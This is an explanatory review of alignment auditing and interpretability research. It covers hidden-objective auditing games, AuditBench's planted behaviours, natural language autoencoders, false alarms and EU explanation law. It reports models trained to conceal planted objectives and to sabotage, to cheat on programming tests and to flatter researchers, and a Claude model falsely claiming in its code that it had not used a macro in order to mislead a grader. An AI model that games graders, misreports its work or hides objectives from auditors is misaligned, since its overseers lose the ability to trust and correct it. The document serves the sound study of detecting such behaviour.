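*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams that played the game found the objective. Fraser-Taliente's team reports that success in the earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data. Interpretability tools could help, but according to Anthropic, they did so by helping the investigator trace the odd behaviour back to the data responsible.

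Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that don't require access to a model's internals. In one, they prompted the model to write the user's next message. In the other, they had it continue plain text outside a conversation. Either may reveal knowledge that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. But conversation alone can fail. Sheshadri's team cites another auditing game from 2025 in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

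The training data was unusually helpful in this game because the invented documents stated the assumption in plain English, which ordinary data seldom does. In the pneumonia data, for example, no patient's record included a statement that asthma was protective.

### Automated investigators

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could talk to the model, analyse its data and use interpretability tools. One agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this by talking to the model. The agents also succeeded at the game Marks had set for people.

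Fraser-Taliente's team reports that Bricken's agents could win that game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, could succeed without this help. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. A report counted as a success if it established that the model under investigation had learned that its habits exploited documented faults in reward models.

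With an NLA but no training data, the investigator won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations during the reply. Some of these descriptions described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder revealed a direction for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

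This is a real improvement, since the NLA's training text did not contain the invented documents. But the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time, even though it was told there was an underlying cause to find. The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found the idea of reward-model bias there. An investigator without that knowledge might have chosen a later layer, where the idea was missing from the descriptions.

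NLAs mainly helped the investigator connect a habit it had already noticed with the underlying objective. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits it found. They raised its success rate when it had all the training data, but not when it had only the data from the first stage. With only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately. More data made it less successful, because it expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

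### Fifty-six planted behaviours

A test with only one hidden objective is small. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. The weaker version of this training used only examples of not confessing, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

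The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and finished each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
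| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. They seem to work by giving the investigator many varied samples to read, since the same techniques were no better than plain conversation when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

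The five tools that read or changed activations included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Over the whole benchmark, plain questioning did about as well as the average of these tools. That average was low partly because of honesty steering, and activation oracles beat plain questioning on eight of the 14 behaviours.

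Sometimes a tool made a large difference. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever it discussed specific laws. For the version that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs using plain conversation, eight using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed directions related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted the investigator to ask about regulation. But two of the text-only tools each succeeded in 15 runs.

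A tool can also reveal evidence without leading to a discovery. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answer only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed directions for competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone who already knew about the cheating would probably have seen the connection at once and taken the directions as confirmation. A better investigator might have discovered the cheating with the same tool.

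### From planted assumptions to natural ones

These benchmarks would be most useful if success at finding planted assumptions predicted success at finding natural ones. Natural assumptions are probably harder to find, for several reasons.

Planted assumptions are narrow. Sheshadri's team cites evidence that brief training on a single subject changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. An assumption learned gradually from billions of sentences may be spread more widely.

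An investigator can also compare a model with a copy from before anything was planted in it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference in activations between original models and copies that hid a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the copies. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after further training, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But if a model learned an assumption during its original training, the only earlier copy to compare it with is a network that had not yet learned anything.

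Investigators do not always need to compare an altered model with the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on 12 models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". Without retraining, each base model's NLA produced descriptions of the altered copies that named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in a text. For three copies of the same base model reading identical text, the NLA named three different words, so it was not just repeating the text. A recurring "moon" in unrelated conversations could make an investigator curious even if she had never heard of the game. But a secret word is an ideal target for such a tool because it already has a name.

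Many natural assumptions have no name. AuditBench can grade a guess because its creators wrote a short description of each behaviour before they trained the model. Nobody has written one for an unsuspected natural assumption, and doing so may be hard even after someone finds the assumption. "The model uses blue padding to recognise aeroplanes" is easy to write, but a natural assumption could depend on a mixture of age, test results and missing measurements for which doctors have no word.

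An investigator in a game also knows that there is something to find, whereas an ordinary model may contain no harmful assumptions or hundreds. An agent would also have failed if it had correctly reported one of Llama's original quirks instead of the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had such quirks before they altered it.

Planted assumptions may be harder to find in one respect, because the models in these games had learned to conceal what they were doing. The pneumonia network had not been trained to conceal anything, so comparing its predictions for similar patients with and without asthma would have exposed its assumption.

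NLAs have also helped researchers investigate natural behaviour. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente's team examined a case where the model had used a macro in its code despite an instruction not to, and had added a line to the code saying it hadn't used one. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model never mentioned grading. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers later used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

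In other cases, somebody had noticed the behaviour first. For example, automated tests showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanation revealed a cause the researchers had not known, but they knew where to look because of the odd output. An assumption that produces no odd outputs in testing, as in the pneumonia project, gives researchers no such starting point.

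### False alarms

Searching widely for unknown assumptions also produces many false leads. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 possible assumptions, of which the model has learned ten. Her method detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others (all figures are invented). She will flag eight real assumptions and about 50 false ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. If she tested a single assumption that she already had good reason to suspect, a flag from the same method would be much more likely to be correct.

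Explanations can cause false alarms by misdescribing the model, as the heatmaps did when they highlighted a tag that a normal model ignored. Interventions can also cause false alarms. When AuditBench's investigator used honesty steering, the models' responses often included confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those instead of the real behaviour. This helps explain why honesty steering did so much worse than plain conversation.

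AuditBench's main score does not directly penalise false alarms, since nine wrong guesses and one right one count as a success. That may be reasonable when a person can check ten guesses with little effort. The score would be a poor measure of a tool that a company used to decide whether to release a model, because the company would not know which of the ten guesses to believe.

An audit therefore also needs models with nothing planted in them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate either error rate well. A procedure that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

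### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of finding something. If $p$ is the probability that a model has a hidden objective before the search, $d$ is the chance that the search would find it, and the search never raises a false alarm, then the probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If there is one, her search has a 15% chance of finding it, which is the best result for NLAs without training data. If she finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls only to 46%.

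Repeating the search helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Twenty independent searches, each with a 15% chance of success, would find the objective at least once 96% of the time. But searches by the same investigator with the same tools tend to fail in the same way. In AuditBench, plain conversation exposed a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely revealed the habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A different tool probably found that habit faster than more conversations would have. A helper model generated messages that users might write, and some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

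Researchers can measure $d$ for planted behaviours by counting successes, but for natural ones they have to estimate it from planted cases that seem similar. A high $d$ for one kind of behaviour may be a poor guide to $d$ for another. Because their saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging the company openly.

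## Do explanations help people understand the model?

An investigator who finds a learned assumption has to explain it to the people who must act on it. She could tell a doctor that a logistic regression for pneumonia gives asthma a weight of −0.5. This is faithful to the model, but it won't help a doctor who doesn't know what the weight multiplies or whether 0.5 is a lot.

Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, while understanding also depends on the reader. Researchers often measure understanding by forward simulation, in which people study a model's explanations and then predict its outputs for new inputs. Mayne's team tested language models' explanations of themselves in a similar way, but had other language models make the predictions.

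### Why a faithful account can fail its reader

Some faithful explanations leave the reader to work out the most important part. A heatmap that highlights a side marker on a chest X-ray may correctly show that the network used the marker, but not whether the marker raised or lowered the predicted chance of disease.

A reader can also generalise wrongly from a faithful explanation of a single case, for example by expecting the model to rate every patient with asthma as low-risk.

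Readers may not notice the problem, because an explanation that makes sense can feel like understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people thought they understood more than they could demonstrate.

### Earlier experiments

Two studies from 2021 found that explanations do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. The models behaved identically but used either few or many features, and the researchers either showed or hid how the models worked.

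People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that these people were overloaded with information. Similarly, a doctor who can see the weight the pneumonia model gives to asthma might be able to predict how it will rate a patient, but still fail to overrule it when it is wrong.

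In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues gave people recommendations from an AI system that was about as accurate as the people themselves. The recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But Baer's team also cites studies in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI.

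Neither study tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. Baer and colleagues review several studies that came closer. In one, people identified birds with help from an AI system, and deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. But this measured their accuracy at identifying birds rather than their understanding of the system.

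In another study, people predicted a model's outputs for images after studying heatmaps from several methods. They did not clearly predict better with methods that had higher faithfulness scores, and for some sets of images they predicted worse. But the heatmaps also differed in complexity, and people can often guess how a model will label a photograph just by looking at it.

### A test with controlled errors

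Baer's team therefore designed a task where prior knowledge would not help. They showed 200 people a series of curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. Each curve combined a random walk, which drifts up and down by chance, with one added shape, either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The added shape took up 30 of the curve's 200 points, at a random position. Because the random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, people could not easily tell by eye which one had been added.

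A heatmap over the curve highlighted the part that determined the class, but participants still had to discover that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

The researchers reported the class that the rule produced rather than a real AI model's prediction, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They then made the heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley, along with irrelevant points next to it.

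Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then made 20 predictions without feedback.

| Share of the true region highlighted | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
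| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People with 70% correct heatmaps did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones, but reducing correctness further, to 55%, made almost no difference. The researchers could rule out a further drop of ten percentage points, which would mean two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. The comparison between 100% and 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% correct heatmaps, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

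Baer and colleagues conclude that some differences in correctness do not affect understanding. They suspect that few people can work out the rule once correctness falls below a threshold between 100% and 70%. But people with 70% correct heatmaps were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The lack of a difference between 70% and 55% could therefore mean either that readers can tolerate errors of this size or that both kinds of heatmap were nearly useless for this task.

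Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the shifted ones were merely uninformative or drew people's attention away from the right place. The percentages also don't correspond to scores on other faithfulness tests, such as those that delete highlighted words, so a developer can't use them to decide how faithful a real explanation method has to be.

### Correct explanations that people could not use

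Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the others scored close to chance. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. In the groups whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

The researchers could not establish why so many people failed even with correct explanations. The random walk sometimes partly hid the added shape, so even someone who knew the rule might have made a few mistakes. The study also took place online, and some participants may not have tried very hard. When participants described what the AI was using, 23 people across all four groups mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. They may have treated the heatmap as the whole answer rather than a guide to where to look.

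Some people could predict the AI's output but could not explain it. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain their predictions, because someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. Baer's team suggests that the 11 who did not describe the rule correctly may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words.

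This matters for learned assumptions because people often have to tell others about them. A doctor who could predict the pneumonia model's ratings but misunderstood the reason for them might warn her colleagues about the wrong feature.

### Feeling informed

The participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although people in these two groups could barely predict the AI.

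Participants' answers to the five rating questions had little to do with how well they predicted the AI, although the answers agreed strongly with one another, which could make a questionnaire look reliable. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. People's sense of understanding was somewhat informative only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and users of a real system usually can't tell whether the explanations are correct. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need repeating.

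If the pattern holds, it weakens much of the evidence that explanation methods help people. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of user studies whose questionnaires mostly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. An explanation method could score well on all of these without making people better at predicting what the model will do.

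### Explanations that respond to the reader

A participant who was confused by Baer's heatmaps could not ask what they meant. Interactive explanations might help, and a review by Hoffman suggests that they are both valuable and neglected. As Afroogh and colleagues summarise it, Hoffman started with 165 articles and selected 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that actually generated explanations. The review sorted these explanations into seven kinds:

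- basic surface features
- examples of success
- examples of failure
- the AI's reasoning
- diagnosis of failures
- exploration
- interactive adaptation

Interactive adaptation contributed most to people's understanding of how a system works but was also the most underused. Most systems gave shallow explanations or did not let users interact with them. The review covers systems built before today's chatbots, so it does not show how well a conversation with a modern language model would work.

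Zhang and colleagues report that static explanations are still more common, although researchers have built many interactive ones. These let users compare cases, filter what they see, ask questions or simulate a change to the input. Simulation and requests for clarification are among the most common forms of interaction.

Simulation has an advantage over conversation. If a doctor changes a patient's asthma entry and the pneumonia model recalculates the risk, the result is certainly true of the model. If she instead asks a language model what would happen, it may answer from general medical knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. That answer would sound sensible but be wrong about the pneumonia model, and follow-up questions could make her more confident in it without correcting it.

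A language model could avoid this error by running the pneumonia model with the changed entry and reporting the result. To find out whether such conversations improve understanding, researchers would need to test whether people can predict the pneumonia model's outputs afterwards. Baer's results suggest that asking people how well they understood the model would not be enough.

### What European law requires

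In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation they can understand. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

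Another Austrian court, which had to enforce this decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the company must do in practice. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the answer. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

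The judgment also requires the information to be given in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" form, according to a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection website. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

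Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a related right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by certain decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that made it. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the areas listed. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

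Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR may therefore limit Article 86's practical effect. But the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerned automated decisions, while the wording of Article 86 seems to include decisions that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output. This difference could matter, for example, to someone whose job application a manager rejected because of an automated score.

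Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept this general starting date but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027. The Article 86 right depends on a system being high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before then.

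### What the methods can supply

The Court's phrase "actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful. Suppose a bank used a language model to write letters explaining why its credit model had refused people. However clear the letters were, they would not meet the standard if they cited reasons that had played no part in the refusals. The Court also rejected giving customers a bare algorithm, which has the opposite problem of being complete and correct but unreadable to them.

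A company with a readable model can meet both demands most easily, by quoting the rule or points that determined the customer's result. A company with a neural network could fit a simpler model to it and quote that, but it would be describing a procedure it had not used. The press release does not address whether a good approximation would be acceptable.

The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to carry out, because a company can run any model again with one entry changed. Suppose a bank requires a score of 600 and an applicant gets 585. The bank reruns the model with her monthly income changed from €2,000 to €2,200, and the score rises to 602. It can then tell her that an income of €2,200 would have been enough. This statement is true of the model, easy to read and possible to check.

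A feature attribution might not provide this information. A score of −40 for income could mean that her income put her 40 points below the average customer, but she would still not know what income she needed.

However, several changes might have led to approval, and the bank could choose which to mention. If a different postcode would also have been enough, the bank could still tell her only about the income. Its explanation would be true, but she would not learn that the model penalised her address. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that left out the postcode would give her much less to challenge.

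Even if the bank mentioned the postcode, she would know only about her own case. A regulator or consumer organisation could collect explanations from many people, or test the model directly if it had access, to find out whether the model had learned to treat a whole district as risky.

Article 86 does not require an organisation to explain what happens inside a model. The organisation might comply by explaining how much weight a manager gave to an automated score and what the other main reasons for the decision were. Labelled neurons or descriptions of activations would help the person affected only if someone turned them into a statement about her data and the decision.

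Companies also need to check whether their explanations are intelligible. Asking customers whether a letter was clear would give weak evidence, because many of Baer's participants felt they understood an AI they could not predict. A better test would be to show people the letter and ask what the system would decide if a certain detail were different. This might be harder than Baer's task, because those participants first practised on 20 examples with the answers, whereas a refused customer usually sees only one decision.
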